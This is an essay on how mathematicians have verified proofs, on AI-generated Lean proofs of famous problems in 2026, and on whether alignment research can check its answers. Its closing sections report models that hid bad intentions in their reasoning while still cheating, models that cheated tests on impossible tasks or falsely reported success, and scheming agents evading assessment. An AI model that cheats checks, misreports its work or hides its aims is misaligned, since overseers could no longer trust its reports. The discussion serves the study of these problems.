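Oscar Zariski and André Weil had by then spent years rebuilding the subject on algebra. In a passage from 1950 that Asvin G. quotes, Zariski called the Italians' theory of surfaces a "stupendous edifice" on "somewhat shaky foundations". He wanted to strengthen it, which he would hardly have attempted if most of it had been wrong. Weil thought that earlier mathematicians had often developed their intuition by painstakingly studying many special examples. On that account, the Italians had checked their claims with both worked examples and proof, but neither check was strict enough as the subject became more complicated.

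Such cases also occur in modern mathematics. Vladimir Voevodsky, who in 2002 won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, found similar ones in his own work. In 1989 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a proof of an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's that connects two classes of highly abstract objects. In October 1998 Carlos Simpson produced an argument implying that their main result was false. In *Univalent Foundations*, the slides of a lecture on how he came to use proof assistants, Voevodsky (2014) writes that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it didn't apply. He continued to believe this until the autumn of 2013.

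Voevodsky gave two reasons why the matter took so long to settle. The first was that Simpson claimed to have a counterexample but couldn't say which step of the original proof was wrong, so the mistake might have been in Simpson's own paper. Heawood, by contrast, could identify the faulty step but had no counterexample to the theorem. Voevodsky's second reason was that he and Kapranov had strong reputations by 1998, so other mathematicians quietly stopped using their result instead of challenging them.

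Another of Voevodsky's errors frightened him more. From 1993 several groups studied and used his paper on motivic cohomology, and none of them noticed that a key lemma was false. He discovered the mistake only in 1999 or 2000, while lecturing on the paper at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where Pierre Deligne was taking notes and checking every step. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if a trusted author wrote it and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. Jacques Hadamard had shown a similar deference to Thomas Stieltjes, who claimed in 1885 to have proved a result close to the Mertens conjecture. Stieltjes never published the proof, and Odlyzko and te Riele think he was probably wrong. Yet when Hadamard proved the prime number theorem, he apologised that his results about the zeta function were weaker than what Stieltjes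 had claimed, and said they might still be of interest because his proofs were simpler.

Quanta Magazine (2015) quotes Voevodsky's warning of "a danger of an accumulation of mistakes" as mathematics becomes larger and more complex. Errors become more likely as arguments get longer, which gives this fear some support, but his own examples are less alarming than he makes them sound. He replaced the false lemma with a weaker and more complicated one that was enough for every application. He also described a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch in which a mistake left nearly all of the claims without support. The replacement for one paragraph took 30 pages and didn't become public until 1993, but it eventually persuaded people. Mathematicians can often repair a broken proof because the faulty step was only one of several reasons they had for believing the theorem. This evidence is biased, though, because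 Voevodsky could list only the errors that somebody had found.

### Twelve referees and a computer

The history of the Kepler conjecture shows what human checkers can and cannot do. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills space more densely than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof in 1998. The proof had about 250 pages of text and about three gigabytes of computer code and data, because Hales had reduced the problem to a very large number of separate calculations.

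The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, far more than a paper normally gets. After about four years the panel's leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005. Hales was not content with 99 per cent, and in 2003 he had started Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof. He and a large team finished on 10 August 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and published an account of it in 2017.

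The referees' confidence was justified. Hales and his collaborators found errors in the original text and published a list of them in 2010, but the theorem and the main strategy survived. The formal proof therefore mostly increased how sure people could be of a result they already believed. It also took about eleven years, even though Hales already understood the argument, which helps explain why mathematicians had always relied on less laborious ways of checking proofs.

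### Was it discernment?

Byrnes thinks that mathematicians relied mainly on discernment, their sense of what is plausible. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he says that ideas can be selected by new external evidence, which is all that evolution has, or by discernment, which is all that mathematicians had before proof assistants. Most intellectual progress involves both, and he compares external evidence to a vehicle's fuel and discernment to its engine and steering wheel. Scientists need discernment to decide which measurements are worth making and what the results mean, and he says that some make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

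Byrnes describes discernment as an internal guide that leaves a person dissatisfied until they find a better way of thinking. He takes this partly from essays by JonahS, who distinguishes it from noticing patterns quickly. Grothendieck, for example, felt slow and clumsy beside other mathematicians, yet he rebuilt the foundations of a large part of their subject. Anecdotes like this make it plausible that discernment matters and that mathematicians have it in different degrees, though they can't show how it is acquired.

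Byrnes's second category lumps together sensing that a theorem ought to be true and checking whether each line of somebody's proof follows from the lines before. Neither uses new external evidence, but only the checking lets a sceptical reader show the author exactly where the argument fails. Greek geometers were already writing proofs that readers could check this way. Mathematicians without proof assistants could therefore still rely on readers to verify proofs, though those readers were slow and sometimes careless.

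One can therefore reply to Byrnes that mathematicians' discernment was largely a product of this checking. A student writes hundreds of proofs, has many rejected by a teacher, and gradually learns to notice a bad step before writing it down. The historical cases mostly support this reply. Voevodsky and the groups that studied his motivic paper presumably had excellent discernment, yet they missed a mistake in it for years, until Deligne checked the argument step by step. In Italy, mathematicians' intuition seems to have become less reliable as they stopped holding one another to careful proofs. The experts who doubted the Mertens conjecture judged well, but they drew on a theorem Ingham had proved.

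Srinivasa Ramanujan is a harder case for the reply. He taught himself mathematics in southern India, largely from a book that listed thousands of results with little or no proof, and he filled notebooks with his own formulas, most of which later mathematicians have proved correct. So a person can develop extraordinary discernment with very little training in proof. But Ramanujan also did a lot of numerical calculation, which gave him another way to catch mistakes. Calculation helped him less with the distribution of prime numbers, where small cases are poor guides, and some of his claims there were false.

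Mathematicians also needed discernment before they could prove anything, because they had to decide what would count as a proof and could not settle that by proof. Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a few logical axioms that he took to be self-evident, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl later objected to some of the standard methods for proving that mathematical objects exist. Von Neumann estimated that their stricter rules would have invalidated or badly complicated half of modern mathematics. Most mathematicians kept the old methods because they gave elegant and useful results and, according to von Neumann, rested on at least as sound a foundation as the existence of the electron. He admitted that his own views on absolute mathematical truth had changed three times during the controversy.

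### Whether correctness is the point

Some philosophers think this discussion pays too much attention to whether proofs are correct. Jeremy Avigad and others defend what philosophers call the standard view, on which an ordinary proof justifies a theorem only if somebody could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that correctness in this formal sense is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to do what mathematicians want from it.

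Besides the familiar problem that a valid proof can establish something trivial, they point out that a proof may be so opaque that nobody learns from it why the theorem holds. They quote William Thurston, who thought Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem caused controversy because people wanted to understand the theorem, not because they doubted it. Yehuda Rav made the same point in an older thought experiment about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. He argued that such an oracle would end mathematics, since people invent most of their new mathematical concepts and methods while searching for proofs.

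Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness isn't necessary, citing errors that did more good than most correct papers. In 1895 Henri Poincaré published *Analysis Situs*, which founded algebraic topology, the study of shapes by algebraic means. It contained so many errors that he wrote five supplements, which still didn't settle everything. At one stage he claimed that an algebraic test could always recognise a three-dimensional sphere, but he then found a different shape that passed it. His next question became the Poincaré conjecture, and work on it and related problems led to four Fields Medals, one of which Grigori Perelman declined. Frege's failure was also productive, because it drew many leading mathematicians into research on the foundations of their subject.

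These examples show that a wrong argument can be valuable, but not that mathematicians could do without a way to find the error. Poincaré reached his conjecture because he discovered his mistake. Without his counterexample, topologists would have learned a false theorem and had no reason to ask the better question. Weatherall and Wolfson accept something close to this. They say that a satisfactory justification ultimately requires a mathematically correct argument, meaning one that would survive indefinite scrutiny, and that incorrect proofs help mathematicians find it. Their dispute with the standard view is mainly about whether formal logic explains why mathematicians' arguments are reliable or merely describes them after the fact.

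Their account of that process is useful whichever side is right about logic. When mathematicians disagree about a difficult new proof, they almost never settle it by formalising the argument. They look for counterexamples, apply the new methods to problems whose answers they know, and check whether the result fits with related theorems. Kapranov and Voevodsky's faulty result did limited damage because enough people made such checks, or at least became wary, long before Voevodsky conceded the error.

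### The counterexample that remains

Mathematics shows that people can accumulate reliable knowledge for centuries with very little new observation of the outside world, relying on human checkers who make mistakes. To do so, they need arguments explicit enough for a stranger to find the faulty step, and some independent ways of testing the conclusions. Mathematics doesn't show that people can make progress by thought alone, if that means never testing their ideas on examples and never having anyone else try to refute them. It also doesn't show what people can achieve with an infallible verifier, since they have hardly ever had one.

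Finding errors also takes time. Heawood took eleven years to catch Kempe's error, and fifty years passed between Severi's claim and Barth's surface. Weatherall and Wolfson know of no error in a central, widely credited result that took more than a century of active research to detect. That is reassuring about mathematics, but a century would be a long time to wait in most other fields. Voevodsky's mistake harmed no one in the 24 years before he saw it, and he could still correct it then.

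## What has happened in mathematics since machines began to write the proofs?

Mathematicians relied for centuries on checkers who made mistakes, so their history can't show how much a nearly infallible checker would help. AI systems now provide a test, because they can submit millions of attempted proofs to the proof checker Lean, which accepts or rejects each one without human help or new observations of the world. If a verifier can take the place of experience, these systems should improve quickly, and they have. In 2023, according to Kontorovich, no AI system could earn a single point at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In November 2026, a mathematician working with an AI model published a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

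### Learning from Lean's verdicts

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system whose barely readable proof Kontorovich accepted in 2025, learns by trial and error, but the trials all take place inside a computer. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on it in November 2025. The training runs in a cycle:

1. A language model translates about a million problems from ordinary prose into Lean. It writes many versions of each, which gives about 80 million formal statements.
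2. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. A neural network suggests the next step, and Lean either rejects the step or shows what remains to be proved.
3. When a search ends in a proof or disproof that Lean accepts, the network trains on it, which makes similar steps more likely in future.
4. The improved network returns to the statements it couldn't settle before.

A failed proof attempt wastes only computing time, as in AlphaZero's games against itself. Mistranslating an olympiad problem does little harm during training, because the result is usually still a statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. At the olympiad, a proof of a mistranslated problem would have scored no points, so people translated those problems by hand.

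For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them before returning to the original. In 2024 it solved three of the six olympiad problems, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Together they finished one point short of a gold medal. Other companies have since built provers that work with Lean. One of these, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a hard competition for university students, according to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean.

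Lean doesn't account for all of this progress, however. Developers claimed gold-medal scores for several AI systems at the 2025 olympiad, and Kontorovich reports that roughly half of those systems worked purely in ordinary language. Such systems can be trained with looser checks, for example by rewarding a model when its final answer matches a known one. All these systems also started from human writing, which contains the results of more than two thousand years of proof and criticism. Their success is good evidence that a reasoner who already knows a lot of mathematics can go much further with a verifier and no new data, but it is much weaker evidence about a field without a comparable body of earlier work.

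### From the olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

The systems moved from competition problems to famous open ones within about a year. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had settled a well-known question from Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recounts. In September the company claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each.

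On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof in every dimension of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a turning needle can sweep out, and another was a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. For the third, OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. This is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, about the masses of the particles the theory predicts, is still open.

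On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line, which limits how irregularly the primes can be spread out. Alpöge chose the general approach. He wrote that Anthropic's model Claude then "far outpaced" him, in a four-page note quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. He warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument might make no sense.

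The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written by hand, and its author didn't fully understand it. The Lean and Mathlib communities took one day to certify it, declaring full confidence in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Twelve referees had spent about four years on Hales's far shorter proof of the Kepler conjecture and ended up 99 per cent certain that it was correct.

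Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Mathematicians are also reading a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked on the same problem without AI. If his proof is correct too, a human could prove the hypothesis without AI, but people will need much longer to check his proof.

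### Which of the 722 manuscripts did a machine check?

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

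The model evidently produced nothing publishable on most of the problems. This hardly matters if a verifier discards the failures, but not all of these manuscripts had been checked in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who has spent years promoting Lean, examined the release in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He found that about 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, which leaves nearly 400 without any.

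OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors, and promised to correct them quickly and keep the old versions public. It has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Those three are less than 1 per cent of the nearly 400 papers, which would be an impressive record if it lasted. The share will probably rise, because it counts only errors found in the first five weeks and few people can read the papers.

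The papers with Lean code also need careful reading. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that come with code, but for about 38 of them the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960. Its Lean code instead proves Corollary 5.4 of the same paper, a result Buzzard considers impressive. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the conjecture, but a reader who sees the paper alongside a successful Lean check could easily assume that it does.

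### A correct theorem with a doubtful paper

The Navier–Stokes result shows a subtler form of this mistake. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to model how liquids and gases move. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that it can, with both a written proof and a Lean proof.

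In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with its Lean code and found that the code often proves something different from what the paper says. In one lemma, the paper bounds the size of a function and its first few derivatives (its rates of change) using four further derivatives of another function. The nearest Lean theorem needs five, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds for the effect of pressure by different arguments.

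In a much simpler example, someone tries to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. He factorises it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that neither factor can be negative. Both claims are wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 but his product equals −1. When Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into Lean, it found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted. The person who wrote the original argument would be wrong to conclude that Lean had confirmed it.

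Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code gives no assurance that OpenAI's written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. OpenAI had described the code as formalising the paper's results, a weaker claim than formalising its arguments. The company has since said that its models may have found two different proofs. Hansen himself thinks that the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

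Their paper also contains a theorem that faithful translation from ordinary mathematical language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The theorem covers all possible texts, including very ambiguous ones, so it doesn't prevent people from comparing a particular paper with a particular Lean file, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

By late November 2026, a group of leading Lean users had written that there seemed to be little doubt that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution was correct, but they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, 2026). Before awarding a prize, the Clay Institute requires publication in a recognised outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's article on the Riemann hypothesis, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167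 年數學難題* (2026). Nobody could therefore receive a prize for OpenAI's solution before September 2028.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down without any external force. As of 25 November, nobody outside their team had reported checking the proof, which depends on a numerical certificate the team had not yet released.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

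In the Navier–Stokes case people at least agree that Lean checked the right theorem, which isn't always so. Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is 3 or more. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the code as a well-formed statement.

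A prover would expose this mistake, because it could never find a proof and would probably find the counterexample. But if somebody accidentally states a problem in a form that is too easy, the prover succeeds and Lean accepts the proof. Mistakes that make a problem easier are therefore more likely to survive than mistakes that make it false. They also tend to produce the most exciting announcements, because a famous problem seems to have been solved with surprisingly little effort.

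Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, often briefly. In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on Erdős Problem 124, which asks what numbers one can make by adding powers of several fixed numbers. Aristotle produced a Lean proof within hours. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a condition in two of them, and without that condition the answer follows from a known result. Aristotle had proved this easier version, so the intended problem remained open. Mathematicians noticed the omission when they looked into why such an old problem had been so easy.

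Erdős himself made the mistake in this case. Comparing the Lean code with either of the two faulty papers would not have revealed the missing condition. To notice the omission, a reader had to know what Erdős meant to ask, or find it suspicious that nobody had answered the question in decades.

A proof can also be correct and prove the intended statement but add nothing new, and Lean cannot detect this. *Formalization of Erdős problems*, a guest post on Buzzard's blog, mentions that Terence Tao solved Problem 987 and formalised his solution without knowing that Erdős himself had already solved it.

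Something similar can happen when the check isn't a formal proof. The research organisation Epoch AI measures AI systems with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. Mathematicians wrote each problem to have a definite answer, so that a program can compare an AI system's answer with the stored one. Epoch has acknowledged that some of the problems contained errors. The program could confirm that an answer matched the stored one, but not that the problem made sense or that the stored answer was right.

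### How people audit a statement

Buzzard argues that nobody should rely on Lean code from an AI system until people have answered four questions about it. The Lean and Mathlib communities went through all four for the Riemann hypothesis:

1. **Does the formal statement say what people mean?** Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had examined.
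2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result. This can be a practical obstacle. When Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines in which Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory and Anthropic had to lend him a much larger one.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Volunteers put the statement alone in a file that relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
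4. **Is the proof valid?** Several kernels accepted it, running on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. He ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's Claude models, and Claude had also helped write the proof. Claude was running proof-checking kernels that other people can run without it, so this overlap is less worrying than it would be if Claude had been giving its opinion of the proof.

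Programs did nearly all of this work. Only the first question requires someone to understand what the mathematics is about, and it is unusually easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and was already in Mathlib. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For Yang–Mills theory, OpenAI asked five physicists to confirm that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

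The classification of finite simple groups is an extreme example of the problem. Simple groups are the basic units of all finite symmetries. The theorem lists them, including 26 "sporadic" ones that belong to no larger family. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, scattered through a library that an AI system wrote. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

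This argument sounds circular, but it has some force. If somebody had defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and there would be no proof to find. But the argument fails if a definition is loose enough to admit extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove. Somebody therefore still has to read the 5,600 lines, or test them on groups whose properties mathematicians already know.

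### How serious is this?

People can now check easily and very reliably whether a proof is valid, but they have no comparable way to check whether it proves the right theorem or whether that theorem is worth knowing. Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters, partly because they want different things from a proof.

Those who mainly want to avoid mistakes are pleased. Mitchell Taylor, a mathematician who uses AI to formalise his own papers, offers instructions for others to do the same. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes Lean as a tool for improving his research. He is in a good position to use it because he knows what his theorems are supposed to state. A reader of hundreds of unfamiliar papers from a company has to work that out first.

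Avigad and colleagues also favour large-scale formalisation, but they worry about doing it quickly and badly. They point out that few people seriously doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so a formal proof is valuable mainly if others can learn from it or build on it. They expect Claude's 13 million lines to be of little lasting use. In an earlier case, a company used AI to formalise a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions. The mathematicians already working on it tried to clean up the code, but found it easier to throw it away and start again. Avigad and colleagues fear that a large, careless project could set the field back by decades, though their examples show wasted effort rather than damage on that scale. They praise some AI work, including the result on unit distances, because other mathematicians have since built on it.

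Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that theorems and proofs were always the "residue" of mathematics, and that its real product is human understanding. He considers choosing definitions and concepts to be half of the work, and wrote in August that no AI system yet did this. The autumn's results are consistent with his view. People had chosen the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem and Yang–Mills theory long before any machine worked on them, and had spent decades explaining why they mattered. AI systems have mostly shown that they can answer questions people already thought worth asking. Collas doesn't claim that they will never choose good questions of their own, but someone would still have to recognise those questions as good.

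The Riemann proof has divided specialists along similar lines. James Maynard of Oxford told the New York Times that he was 98 or 99 per cent sure it was correct, but added that mathematicians had really wanted to know why the hypothesis is true. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge because others can now begin to study the argument. Alpöge admits that the code is full of "garbage" and expects that most of the argument will turn out to be unnecessary.

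These complaints are mostly about understanding, and they matter less to anyone who only needs the answer. Number theorists have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results are now secure even if nobody ever reads the 17 million lines. A mistake in the statement would be far more serious for these number theorists, because they would be relying on a theorem that nobody had proved.

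## Does alignment research lack experiments, or a way to check its answers?

Alignment researchers already run many experiments, and faster than most scientists can. A biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow, but a researcher studying a small language model can retrain it in half an hour and inspect every number inside it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls the experimental side of the field an unusually empowered empirical discipline. But he doubts that experiments can settle everything alignment researchers need to know. His essay asks whether AI systems could safely take over the research, and much of his answer depends on whether people could tell good work from bad.

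### Judging by metric, by experiment and by argument

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. People judge "number go up" research by whether a precise measurement improved. Language model developers do this when they measure how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and alignment researchers do it when they lower the rate at which a model flatters its users.

"Normal science" is harder to score. Biologists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what that interpretation predicts. They can disagree about all of this and still make progress, because further experiments rule out some answers. Carlsmith also counts mathematics as normal science, since people have judged proofs fairly well even without proof assistants. His examples from alignment include work by Betley and colleagues, who trained language models to write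 insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. Baker and colleagues trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that it kept cheating but hid its intentions. Anyone who doubts these results can repeat the experiments or test a different explanation.

In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some political debates. His examples from alignment include descriptions of how an AI system might cause a catastrophe, attempts to define agency precisely, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

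He defines conceptual research by the checks available, regardless of the kind of thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual achievement, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because other physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. A forecast about 2040 does qualify because, although it has a right answer, nobody can look it up when deciding today whether to believe the forecast. Research can also stop being conceptual. Early arguments that a model might deceive its trainers were conceptual when people wrote them, but became partly testable once models were capable enough.

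Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record at judging conceptual research. Philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are good, but much less about which conclusions are true. He expects that building a safe superintelligence will take a lot of conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that, without any major conceptual advance, people could build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers, which could then help with the rest of that work.

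Experiments could also improve how people judge conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and see whether an AI system helps those people catch the mistakes. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to reach the same results. Or they could train a model on problems of difficulty 1 and test it at difficulty 2, to estimate how it would do at difficulty 3, where nobody can check the answers.

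All of these experiments use questions whose answers somebody knows. They would show how well a method works on those questions, but researchers would still have to decide whether it works as well on questions whose answers nobody knows. Carlsmith acknowledges that the test of increasing difficulty fails if a model deliberately misleads its examiners, since it could behave well at every level people can check.

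### What makes an answer easy to check?

In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes called the division into three an unnecessary distraction. He thought Carlsmith should just have talked about progress that is easy or hard to verify. Byrnes used the idea of discernment from *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* to explain how scientific disputes end. In his account, a few people with good discernment work out the answer from hints. Because others doubt them, these people then collect more and more direct evidence until the doubters give in. He imagined a geologist with seven lines of evidence for plate tectonics who goes to the middle of the Atlantic to find more.

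Philosophers can't do this to one another, which Byrnes thinks is why bad philosophical ideas survive. It also means nobody can establish who the bad philosophers are, so they get promoted and hire others like themselves. He wrote that, to a first approximation, human institutions make systematic progress only where "idiot-proof verification exists". He added that this needs an appropriate definition of "idiot", and mathematics shows why the definition matters. Percy Heawood's readers needed some training to see that his map refuted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. The check was good enough for mathematics to progress because any competent reader could make it, including one who had believed Kempe.

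Carlsmith replied that he was happy to say verification is what ultimately matters, but that people should also ask what makes it easy. He thinks experiments and formal methods are among the most important things that do. He and Byrnes largely agree that a field needs verification, but Carlsmith's version is more useful to someone deciding what to build because it names two ways to get it.

Another commenter, apparently John Wentworth, objected that experimental science also depends on conceptual work. He had wanted to know how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Some sources gave about one millisecond and others about ten. As far as he could tell, the shorter figure came from timing how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells and assuming that the cells had reabsorbed it. He thought most of it had drifted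 out of the gap instead. Repeating the measurement would give one millisecond again, so somebody had to notice that it was measuring the wrong thing. In *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, Wentworth writes that he assumes by default that every empirical paper on machine learning has the same problem. That assumption is sweeping, but the example does show that a repeatable result can support a wrong conclusion.

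Carlsmith answered that once somebody suggests the mistake, biologists can test the suggestion, even if it came from an AI system. The commenter agreed that when a system reports that a paper has overlooked something, a researcher can usually confirm it, but said the researcher can't confirm that nothing is missing when the system reports that the paper looks fine. He said language models had already praised a theory of his without mentioning that it contained a basic confusion.

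This objection identifies an advantage that proof has over most other checks. One example is enough to show that an argument has a flaw, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every possible flaw. A proof-checking kernel can do this for a formal proof by checking every step. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a safety case has much weaker evidence that it is sound, because they may have missed a flaw.

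Carlsmith also pointed out that every science would have this trouble with AI assistants, so companies would have strong commercial reasons to fix it. The commenter roughly agreed. In the essay, however, Carlsmith argues that this is only limited comfort for alignment researchers, because developers can restart a training run ruined by bad advice but may not get another chance if bad advice leaves a serious mistake in a safety case.

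### Errors that reviewers approve

In May 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute described how such a mistake could go unnoticed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. Together they estimate the probability that the new agents are not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, developers start using the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could end in catastrophe even if none of the agents sabotages the research.

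Their argument is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and people tend to misjudge in consistent ways. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy, because nobody can write down exact rules for it, but people do it reliably. Proving a theorem isn't fuzzy. Deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a much more capable model is fuzzy, and people may regularly get it wrong without finding out.

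Combining evidence is another such task. Suppose developers begin with even odds that a new model is scheming, then read ten papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the results are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1 (2^10), and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten papers depend on the same doubtful assumption, they might together provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at 1 in 3. The developers could mistakenly treat the results as independent even if every paper were correct about its own experiment.

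Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why mistakes by AI systems could be harder to catch than human ones. Training on reviewers' approval favours errors the reviewers miss, as Wentworth had warned about human ratings. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, and they can produce more papers than anybody can read carefully. Some of their errors may be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested could read.

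Some of this already happens in a cruder form. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors easily, but they don't estimate how many serious errors would survive review. A model's behaviour on impossible tasks is also weak evidence of how often it would spoil ordinary research. Bowkis and colleagues give plausible reasons to expect AI research to be worse than human research, but nobody has yet measured the difference.

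Bowkis and colleagues accept that other fields have recovered from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the aether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment was evidence against this, and physicists abandoned the idea after Einstein published special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think alignment researchers can't rely on it at all, because developers might use a dangerous system before anyone finds the error in its assessment. The argument from missing feedback therefore also applies to the people who judge the research.

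Bowkis and colleagues discuss two remedies. The first is to train agents on easier tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. And nobody could measure whether it was getting better at designing tests without already being able to judge the tests it designs.

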